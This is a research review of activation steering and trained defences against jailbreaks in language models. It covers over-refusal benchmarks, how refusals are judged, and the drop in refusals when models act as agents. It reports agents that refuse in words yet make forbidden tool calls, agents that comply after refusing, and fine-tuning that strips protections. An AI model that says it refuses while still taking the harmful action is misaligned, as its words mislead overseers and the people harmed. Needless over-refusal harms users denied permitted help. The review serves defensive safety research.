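In the pump example, the model would write that the pump is running against a closed valve and that this is dangerous. Suppose this judgement adds a third number to later activations, 1 for dangerous and −1 for safe. The dangerous states become (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and the safe ones become (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1). A flat boundary on the third number now separates dangerous states from safe ones, which makes it easier for a linear method to act on the distinction. Complete erasure is still not guaranteed, because the danger can be recovered from the first two numbers.

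COCA significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks, whether or not they resembled its training data. The models remained strong at mathematics and coding, and the benefit appeared with several intervention methods and model architectures.

COCA depends on the model naming the concept correctly. If a disguise leads the model to describe a harmful request as harmless, it will misclassify the request, even if it separates harmful and harmless concepts clearly. Unlike circuit breakers, COCA also requires more compute for each answer, because the written reasoning takes extra tokens.

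### Trained in or added at run time

Developers seldom need to choose between training and steering based on the extra computation per request. Circuit breakers and HARC add none, because the developer can merge their adapters into the weights. Adding one steering vector in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes only 4,096 additions per token, compared with billions of multiplications for the rest of the computation. Only the more elaborate steering methods, such as Hegazy and colleagues' controller, slow a model noticeably.

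Monitoring activations at run time can also protect a model almost as well as training does. Zou and colleagues used their circuit-breaker data to train a small probe that checked every token of the answer and substituted a refusal when it detected harm. Across five test settings, the attack success rate in Llama 3 8B was 32.6% without protection, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Both defences had an over-refusal rate of 6.2%. The attackers did not optimise against the probe, so its 6.8% may be too low.

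An operator can turn steering off and immediately restore the original model, while undoing merged training requires a saved copy of the old weights or the adapter. However, steering gives no protection once a developer publishes the weights. Trained protection comes with the weights, but someone determined to remove it can do so fairly quickly. In *HARC*'s tests on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed the method's protection, while circuit breakers still gave partial protection until about 400. HARC changes a narrower part of the model's activations than circuit breakers do, which helps preserve ability but probably makes the change easier to undo. Even well-meant training can weaken the protection. Applying DPO after HARC lowered Llama's harm score to 0.015 but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260.

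Steering also suits operators whose customers need different settings. A company can steer strongly for a children's service and weakly for a security firm with a single set of weights. If the protection were merged into the weights, the company would need a separate copy of the model for each setting.

Adapters that the operator keeps separate offer a compromise. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, train one adapter on advice and stories that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models. They train a second on similar texts about careful work, with no moral content, and subtract it to remove effects of style and format. The result is a single change ΔW, which the operator applies at any strength:

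W' = W + αΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the original model. An operator could raise α for a suspicious conversation without retraining the model or ending the exchange. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained a version that steers activations, in which a learned gate sets the steering strength at each token.

In Qwen3.5 4B, these methods did about as well as a plain refusal vector against single-message jailbreaks. Against two kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, they raised the share of attempts the model withstood by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from the refusal vector. Multi-turn attacks had also revealed weaknesses in circuit breakers. At normal strength, the methods increased over-refusal by 10 to 18 points, about as much as the refusal vector did, and somewhat reduced performance in coding and tool use.

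A defender who trains the intervention into the weights still has to choose examples, and usually needs many more of them than a difference in means does. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the protection carried over poorly to new jailbreaks. The adapters that worked were trained on about 18,000 documents showing good conduct in difficult situations, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks among them, so varied examples may matter more than a close match to known attacks. The choice of harmless text also matters, since the adapter trained only on careful work made the model less resistant to jailbreaks than it was before.

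## How steering is tested, and its effect on jailbreak resistance

A steering method can do well on some tests and still be a poor safeguard. The plain refusal vector, for example, stopped every jailbreak against Qwen but left it unable to do arithmetic. A full evaluation needs several kinds of test because each can reveal failures that the others miss.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
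| Plainly worded harmful requests | A vector too weak to cause refusal |
| The same requests inside jailbreaks | Protection that depends on plain wording |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Refusals triggered by alarming words |
| Ordinary harmless requests | Needless refusals in everyday use |
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | Lost ability |
| Quality of written answers | Garbled text that counts as safe because it contains nothing harmful |
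| Time per token | Delay, such as the 30% to 60% that Hegazy and colleagues' controller added |
| Attacks aimed at the defence itself | Protection that lasts only until attackers adapt, as with JBShield |

Tests of steering differ in how much the attacker knows. In the weakest, the attacker sends a fixed list of prompts. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also test attackers who revise their requests after seeing the steered model's answers, but who know nothing about the steering. In the hardest test, the attacker has full access to the steered model. Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer this way.

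Small weaknesses matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. At a refusal rate of 90%, the chance rises to 65%. Real attempts are not independent, but a test that sends each request only once will still understate the risk.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

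*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the most common test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It includes 25 questions of each of ten types, such as figures of speech, violence in video games and definitions of alarming words. It also has 200 harmful counterparts, written with as few changes as possible, so that a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. The harmful questions help identify models that score well on the harmless ones only because they answer everything.

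Models that failed tended to react to single words. For example, Llama 2, with its original system prompt, took a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs.

A bad score on XSTest shows a definite weakness, but a good score is much less informative. The questions are single English sentences with no surrounding conversation. They have also become too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues noted in *OR-Bench* (2024) that Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of them properly.

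Cui and colleagues built their larger test automatically, using language models. One model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five harmless look-alikes, and three others voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to check that models still refuse harmful requests, as with XSTest's harmful counterparts.

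The voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts and correctly passed 96% of harmless ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, the models would pass 16 harmful and 864 harmless prompts out of every 1,000, so 1.8% of the final set would be harmful. Cui and colleagues put the true share below that. At 1.8%, the 80,000 prompts would include about 1,450 harmful ones, more than the whole hard subset. Mislabelled prompts could well be more common in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse prompts that are actually harmful. A model that answers every hard prompt may therefore be answering some it should refuse.

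Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rates of refusing harmful and harmless prompts. A steering method that raises both rates may only be moving a model along this trade-off. A fairer comparison holds one rate fixed and compares the other, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with their refusal vectors.

### Judging the answers

Röttger and colleagues read every answer themselves and sorted it into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as an answer that first declines and then helps anyway. Two people labelled each answer, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. The researchers then tried two cheaper methods on the same answers: searching for stock phrases and asking GPT-4. These are the refusal rates each method gave, counting partial refusals as refusals:

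| Model and questions | Read by people | Stock phrases | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, harmless | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, harmless | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, harmful | 100% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral 7B, harmful | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

(Llama 2 had its original system prompt here, and Mistral had none.)

The phrase search produces both false positives and false negatives. It counted a sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry", and it missed most of Mistral's refusals, which used other wording. GPT-4, used as a judge, mostly overlooked partial refusals and declined to classify 11 of Mistral's answers because they were so harmful.

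Both methods ranked the models much as people did, so they are accurate enough for a rough comparison but not for measuring a change of two or three points, which steering studies often report. The error may not cancel out between the steered and unsteered model, because steering can change the wording of refusals as well as their number. In Joad and colleagues' tests, some vectors produced short expressions of confusion, which a phrase search could easily miss.

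The gap between phrase matching and GPT-4 can also be small. Cui and colleagues found a difference of only 2.4% for one version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. Phrase matching works when a model refuses in predictable words, so researchers have to check it again for each model and each steering vector.

To check whether the other answers are dangerous, many studies use a classifier trained to recognise harm. Xiong and colleagues used one that decides whether an answer is both harmful and relevant to the request. Such a classifier takes little compute and is consistent, but it applies the definition of harm it was trained on. It may also be less reliable on steered text, which, unlike its training text, can be partly garbled or half refusal and half answer.

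A general language model with written instructions is a more flexible judge. The one in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* has three labels: safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. Under its instructions, an opening such as "Sure" does not make an answer harmful, but a refusal that leaks usable details counts as a jailbreak. The researchers leave incomprehensible answers out of the total. Otherwise, a vector that broke the model would appear to make it safer. If 8 out of 100 answers are harmful and 20 are incomprehensible, the attack success rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

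Newer judges' labels appear to match human labels closely. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels for over-refusal with a person's on 250 answers, and the labels matched on 248. But the paper's models refuse few harmless prompts, so most of those answers were probably easy cases. The check also did not cover harmful answers, which are harder to judge.

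### What a percentage means in real traffic

Tests usually contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but most real requests are harmless. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Suppose also that steering raises the refusal rate for harmful requests from 80% to 95%, but raises the rate for harmless ones from 1% to 4%.

| | Without steering | With steering | Change |
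|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | 99 | 396 | +297 |

On a test with 100 prompts of each kind, this would look like 15 gained for 3 lost. In traffic, the operator refuses about 20 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. The share of refusals that are justified falls from 45% to 19%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, the number of extra needless refusals for each harmful request stopped is

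(1 − p) × rise in over-refusal ÷ (p × rise in refusals of harmful requests)

which here is 0.99 × 0.03 ÷ (0.01 × 0.15) = 19.8. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, it would be about 200.

Whether steering is worth the needless refusals depends on the harm it prevents. Twenty needless refusals are reasonable if steering stops one request that could help someone build a weapon, but hard to justify if it only stops one rude joke. An operator can reduce needless refusals by steering only on certain topics.

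The calculation needs an over-refusal rate measured on ordinary traffic, which XSTest does not provide. Suppose one in 50 harmless requests resembles an XSTest question, and steering raises the refusal rate on those by 20 percentage points without affecting the rest. Of the 9,900 harmless requests, 198 would resemble XSTest questions, and the operator would wrongly refuse about 40 more of them. If the refusal rate rose by 20 points on all harmless requests, the operator would wrongly refuse 1,980 more. An evaluation should therefore report over-refusal on both ordinary requests and harmless requests that look alarming.

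Small test sets make such rates uncertain. A rise from 1% to 4% on XSTest amounts to seven or eight questions.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Many studies check general ability with MMLU, where the model picks one of four answers. Scoring usually depends on a single letter, so the test can miss damage that appears only when the model has to write several sentences or recall a fact without seeing answer choices.

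Testing a steered model only on MMLU can miss a loss in performance. When Li and Kasneci steered Qwen 2.5 14B away from describing itself as a capable language model, its MMLU score barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.0%. But its score fell from 62.5% to 53.0% on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, and from 90.3% to 87.3% on GSM8K, which requires written working.

An unchanged score can also mean that the test could not detect a change. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU without steering and with every vector listed. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Each of the four Qwen models also kept the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, whatever the vector. When Li and Kasneci steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at the same layer, its score changed by several points, so the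 steering probably had no effect during the first paper's TriviaQA test.

Text quality has to be measured separately, often with perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, calculate it only on answers to ordinary requests, because stock refusals are fluent and would give a misleadingly good score to a model that refuses everything. Text that repeats one phrase is also predictable, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee a good answer, and someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

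### Less over-refusal and weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé III tested whether steering meant to reduce over-refusal preserves a model's general ability, its refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, and its refusal of the same requests inside jailbreaks. They also reviewed the evaluations in 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most covered general ability, only two covered a closely related behaviour such as refusal, and none covered whether that behaviour held up under attack.

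The experiments compared five ways of computing the vector on four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. One took the difference in means, another used the weights of a linear classifier, and two learned a vector by gradient descent. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computed a direction for needless refusals and removed the part it shared with the direction for justified refusals. Each vector came from 256 training examples. In the main experiments, all five methods also used harmful requests, so that the model would keep refusing them.

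The researchers chose the steering strength that best separated alarming-looking harmless prompts from harmful ones on held-out examples. They then ran 500 test prompts for most measures. For the jailbreak test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,500 cases. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, scored the answers to harmful requests, and higher safety scores are better. The results for the difference in means are typical:

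| Model | Alarming-looking harmless prompts answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The safety score on jailbreaks, shown in the last column, fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. (The paper's text gives drops of 35% to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, but these are relative to the starting score of 55%. The absolute drops are 19 to 30 points.) On plain harmful requests, the change ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. Taken alone, the first two result columns suggest a successful method with a modest drawback in the Llama models.

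Steering mostly preserved general ability, except that one trained vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points and made its text much less fluent. The difference-in-means vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 points. This drop was not statistically significant, so a finding of "no significant loss" does not rule out some damage. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K even without steering because it did not follow the required answer format, but more lenient marking also showed that steering made little difference.

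Partial orthogonalisation came closest to the goal. It lowered refusal of plain harmful requests by at most 3 points in all four models, but the safety score on jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, it raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 43% to 100%, which is suspiciously high if some of those prompts are harmful.

Goyal and Daumé III looked for the reason in the activations and found that harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. The toy model from earlier, which refuses whenever the first number is above 2, illustrates why this matters. Suppose that number is 3 for a plain harmful request, 2.2 for a jailbroken one and 2.3 for a harmless question about a prop knife. The model refuses all three. Steering that subtracts 0.5 changes the numbers to 2.5, 1.7 and 1.8. The model still refuses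 the plain harmful request and now answers the prop knife question, as intended, but it also answers the jailbroken request.

Steering is usually tested on plain harmful requests, which are so far from the boundary between refusing and answering that moderate steering doesn't make the model answer them. The held-out examples used to set the steering strength had the same limitation, as did the harmful requests used to compute the vector. Computing the vector without those requests changed the results little.

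A defender could add jailbreaks to the examples, but Goyal and Daumé III warn that this may not protect against new ones. Their test used a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, so attackers who adapted to the steered model might have succeeded even more often. SCANS, which subtracts the refusal vector when a request looks harmless, could have the same weakness.

### Vectors with unrelated purposes

Steering to reduce over-refusal might be expected to affect safety, but Xiong and colleagues found that steering for a purpose unrelated to refusal also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They used a vector that makes a model write its answers in JSON, a structured data format. They computed it from harmless requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. The vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 8B and from 69% to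 81% in Gemma 7B.

A second vector, meant to make the models more willing to help, had the same side effect. This is less surprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The attack success rate rose more when attackers could revise their requests, and in some cases it came close to 99%.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors make an answer less likely to open with a refusal. An answer in JSON normally starts with a bracket, so it doesn't open with "I'm sorry". If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, changing their format could remove much of its effect. Xiong and colleagues also report that the vectors moved harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones.

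*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers a way to predict which vectors will make jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The researchers computed vectors for nine behaviours, such as flattering the user, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded and inside two simple jailbreaks. The vectors usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but some raised it by more than 30 points when the jailbreaks were used.

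A vector's effect on jailbreaks was hard to predict from the name of its behaviour. Vectors for flattery and openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while one for cooperating with other AI systems made them less successful. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also lowered the attack success rate, but it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

The overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For each vector, the researchers measured how many points the attack success rate rose per unit of steering strength, then fitted a straight line:

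rise per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r)

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from refusal make attacks easier. Under one jailbreak, γ₁ was −37 in Llama 2 7B and −193 in Qwen 2.5 32B. In the larger model, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. The line explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. It explained almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, although the cosine did predict the effect in that model on plain requests and under the other jailbreak. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors.

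The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But the slope also depends on vector length, because a unit of strength moves an activation further when the vector is longer. Li and Kasneci halved their training strength for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model because its activations are larger at the steered layer. Longer vectors in the larger models may therefore account for part of the trend.

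If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should repair the vector. The researchers subtracted the part of each vector that lay along r:

v' = v − (v · r) r

where r has length one. This reduced the average change in attack success rate, but only by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore predicts the damage well but accounts for only a small part of it directly. One explanation they give is that refusal depends on several directions, as the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest. Removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector back into a push against refusal.

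### Finding and removing the harmful part

Li and Kasneci, who both worked on that study, responded with a method that learns which direction to remove. They call it Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering and abbreviate it to CAST, but it is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' conditional method of that name. It removes one direction b of length one and stretches the result back to the vector's original length:

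v* = (v − (v · b) b) · ‖v‖ / ‖v − (v · b) b‖

If v = (−1, 2) and the learned direction is b = (1, 0), removal gives (0, 2), and stretching gives (0, 2.24). The method finds b by gradient descent, with one goal and two limits:

- On harmful requests, the steered model should give refusal words such as "cannot" at least as much probability as the unsteered model does.
- On prompts about the target behaviour, the model's predictions must stay close to those with the original vector.
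- On harmless prompts, refusal words must not become more likely.

During training, a multiplier on each limit rises while the model violates that limit and falls while the model stays within it, so nobody has to set the balance by hand. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench's hard subset. The harmful requests appear both on their own and inside three kinds of jailbreak.

Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power, and describing oneself as a capable language model. These are the attack success rates averaged over the behaviours and seven test settings, one with plain requests and six with different jailbreaks:

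| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned direction removed about 93% of the added risk in Llama and more than all of it in the two Qwen models. The gains carried over to three kinds of jailbreak not used in training. The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect. When a judge rated written answers for the target behaviour, the vectors averaged 105% of their original effect in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. When Qwen 14B was steered towards the behaviours rather than away from them, the figure was only about 75%, although a multiple-choice version of the test showed no loss in that case.

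Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harm to safety can be separated from its purpose. The practical result supports them, but removing a harmful part doesn't fully explain the Qwen figures. If the vector had lost everything that affects refusal, the attack success rate should have returned to the unsteered level, but it fell below that level. The rest of the vector must therefore make jailbreaks less effective, which the training objective rewards.

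The two parts also lie close together. In one test on Llama, training without the limit on harmless prompts raised over-refusal by 13 points, and training without either limit raised it by 50 points. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as tightly entangled with the parts of the model responsible for the intended behaviour and for appropriate refusals. Removing two, four or eight directions instead of one did not consistently help.

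After the repair, over-refusal on XSTest was still up to 3.2 points higher than in the unsteered model. The loss of general ability stayed about the same because the method is not designed to correct it. Positive steering lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about 6 or 7 points with either version of the vectors.

Li and Kasneci say that the average attack success rate was never more than five points above the unsteered level in any setting, but those averages combine the three behaviours and can hide larger increases. When Llama was steered at the highest strength with the vector for accepting correction, one jailbreak still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47.2 points more often with the original vector.

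The repair is also much slower than computing the vector, because learning b takes 90 minutes or more on a data-centre graphics processor. Developers have to repeat it for each vector, because the learned directions are similar but not the same. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three behaviours and removed this average from a new flattery vector in Qwen 7B. This reduced the added risk from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for the flattery vector itself brought the attack success rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

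## Why models refuse less often when they have tools

Nearly all the tests described so far measured what a model writes, but companies also use language models as agents that can send emails, query databases and run code. Several studies have found that the same model refuses fewer harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot, even when nobody disguises the requests. A defender who has tuned a steering vector on chat prompts therefore needs to know what changes when the model gets tools.

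### What an agent adds to a chat model

An agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that turns some of the model's output into actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to tell the landlord that the boiler has broken. Making a model into an agent doesn't require changing its weights.

1. The harness opens the input with a role prompt, which tells the model that it is an assistant that gets things done with tools.
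2. It adds a tool schema for each available tool. The schema for an email tool gives its name, its purpose and the fields it needs, such as a recipient and a message.
3. The model generates a tool call, a short structured text that names the email tool and fills in the fields.
4. The harness detects the call, sends the email and adds the returned result, here a confirmation, to the model's input.
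5. The model runs again on the longer input. It either makes another call or writes a closing message, which ends the run.

All of this text comes before the model's next output, so all of it can affect whether the model refuses. Tools also change how a response can begin. A chat model that doesn't begin with "I cannot" usually begins with some version of "Sure", but an agent can also begin with a tool call. Tool calls are usually in JSON, and Xiong and colleagues found that steering models towards JSON was enough to make them comply with more harmful requests.

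Chiang et al. (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, link weaker refusal in web agents to three features of the harness: it puts the user's goal in the system prompt, has the model act in many steps, and feeds back a growing record of pages and past actions. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), returned web pages on the topic of a harmful request made two Qwen 2.5 models much less likely to refuse it, while off-topic pages had far less effect.

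### Refusing in words and withholding the action

If a chatbot writes "I can't help with that" and stops, the user gets nothing. When an agent writes the same sentence, the user is protected only if the agent also makes no harmful tool call. A run can end in four ways:

| | No forbidden tool call | Forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| **The model refuses in words** | Full refusal | The action happens anyway |
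| **The model does not refuse in words** | Harmless answer or failed attempt | Compliance |

A test that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two columns.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused a request in words but still made a forbidden tool call. The models had mock tools from six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and most forbidden calls fetched private data. One version of the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool. Under that prompt, 219 runs, about 5%, still combined a refusal with a forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused.

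Some of these cases are less alarming when the order of events is taken into account. Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the tool call as simultaneous, but they scored only the final message, which comes after all the calls. A model may have fetched the data, recognised it as private and declined to pass it on, which still gives some protection to the person whose data it is. If the tool had transferred money, refusing afterwards would not have reversed the transfer.

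Forbidden-call rates are also hard to compare across models because models differ in how often they use tools at all. Without a safety instruction, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Using no tool is often the right response to such requests, so leaving out the runs without calls is unfair to a cautious model. But counting them makes a model that rarely uses tools for any purpose look safer than it is.

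Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the choice of words. The processes cannot be fully separate, because the safety instruction also reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models. In GPT-5.2, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%.

### How AgentHarm scores an agent

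A test of harmful actions needs tasks that an agent can carry out. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. Versions with less detail and versions with a hint about which tool to use first bring the total to 440. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so the agent's actions don't affect the real world.

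Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For a task about a forged passport, for example, the harmless counterpart is to find the right consular office and report a lost passport. Performance on the harmless tasks shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

AgentHarm scores refusal and task completion separately. A language model judges whether the agent's messages, taken together, amount to a refusal. The harm score, which measures task completion, gives partial credit on a checklist written for each task. A checklist might cover whether the agent used every necessary tool, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and produced a message that served the purpose. Ordinary code checks most points, and a language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic.

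With the separate scores, readers can tell whether a low harm score comes from refusals or from low ability. Gemini 1.0 Pro had a harm score of only 7.4%, partly because it refused 75.5% of the harmful tasks. It also scored only 39.7% on the harmless tasks it attempted, so it would have done limited damage even without refusing. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest, about the same as on harmless ones.

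Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.6% and 95.5%. The requests in the two versions differ somewhat, so the tools may not account for the whole gap in refusal rates.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

The gap was much larger for browser agents. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 harmful chat requests with versions for an agent that controls a web browser. For example, a chat request to write a harmful email became a request to write and send it. With plainly worded requests, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B stayed low, at 11% and 10% as agents.

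Kumar and colleagues tried to find the cause by adding parts of the agent setup to the chatbot one at a time. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request made little difference, except in Gemini 1.5. Giving the models dummy tools also left them about as safe as before. Kumar and colleagues suspect that safety training covers long inputs and tool calls separately, but not the combination that agents face.

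In some runs, the agent wrote a refusal, sometimes several times, and then continued with the task. Writing a refusal evidently did not end the run, which could last ten steps. Each step after a refusal gives the model another chance to comply, much as repeated attempts help an attacker.

These browser agents used models from 2024. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested newer models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna, on 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful. The researchers sent each request to the model alone and to the same model inside five scientific harnesses. The table gives the share of plainly worded requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of three tries.

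| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

The effect depends on the harness and the model. STELLA never increased harmful answers, while DrugAgent greatly increased them in three of the four models. Greater scientific ability does not explain the difference. On a set of hard science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 76%, and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%.

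GPT-6-Luna's harmful answers did not increase in any harness, even though it explicitly refused only 46% of the requests on its own and 9% inside DrugAgent. The judges evidently did not count most of its other answers as harmful, perhaps because they were incomplete or wrong. If so, harmful answers could become more common as models get better at chemistry.

The harmful outputs were written answers, not actions, so a harness can weaken ordinary refusals as well as lead to harmful tool calls. The experiment changed the instructions, tools and number of steps together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

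### Eight models in five settings

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of these changes. They gave AgentHarm's tasks to eight open models, keeping the wording of each task the same while they varied what surrounded it:

- **Plain chat:** The model is a "helpful assistant" and has to answer in prose.
- **Role only:** The prompt describes an autonomous agent that should use its tools, but provides none.
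- **Tools visible:** The input includes the schemas of seven general tools and of those the task needs. The prompt describes an agent without urging it to use them, and the model still has to answer in prose.
- **Tools urged:** This is the same, except that the role prompt recommends using the tools.
- **Told to act:** The model has to carry out the task with the tools.

They used three wordings of each instruction and averaged the results. These are the refusal rates for harmful tasks:

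| Model | Plain chat | Role only | Tools visible | Tools urged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
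| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Every model refused less often when instructed to act than in plain chat. The drop ranged from 15.5 points in Gemma 4 12B to about 84 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The agent role alone had little effect on refusal and sometimes increased it. Showing the models tools without encouraging their use accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model. When the role prompt also encouraged tool use, the share was 35% to 88%.

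In the settings with tools, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a model as complying if it called one of the functions the task needed. If they applied that rule consistently, the models in the two middle settings made the harmful call rather than just being more willing to discuss the task, even though the instruction was to answer in prose.

The result from Rodríguez and colleagues seems to contradict that of Kumar and colleagues, whose dummy tools did not make chatbots less safe. The results may differ because Rodríguez and colleagues always included the functions that the harmful task required and told the model it was working in a live environment. The models also differ, and the result for browser agents comes from larger commercial systems.

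Some of the chat refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. The safety classifier that judged the chat answers also counted between 30% and 82% of the *harmless* tasks as refused, depending on the model, and many of those answers said that the model could not send an email or run a search. For harmful tasks, this probably matters little in five of the models, because more than nine in ten of their refusals mentioned the harm. Most refusals from the two Llama models gave no reason, so the size of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate is less certain.

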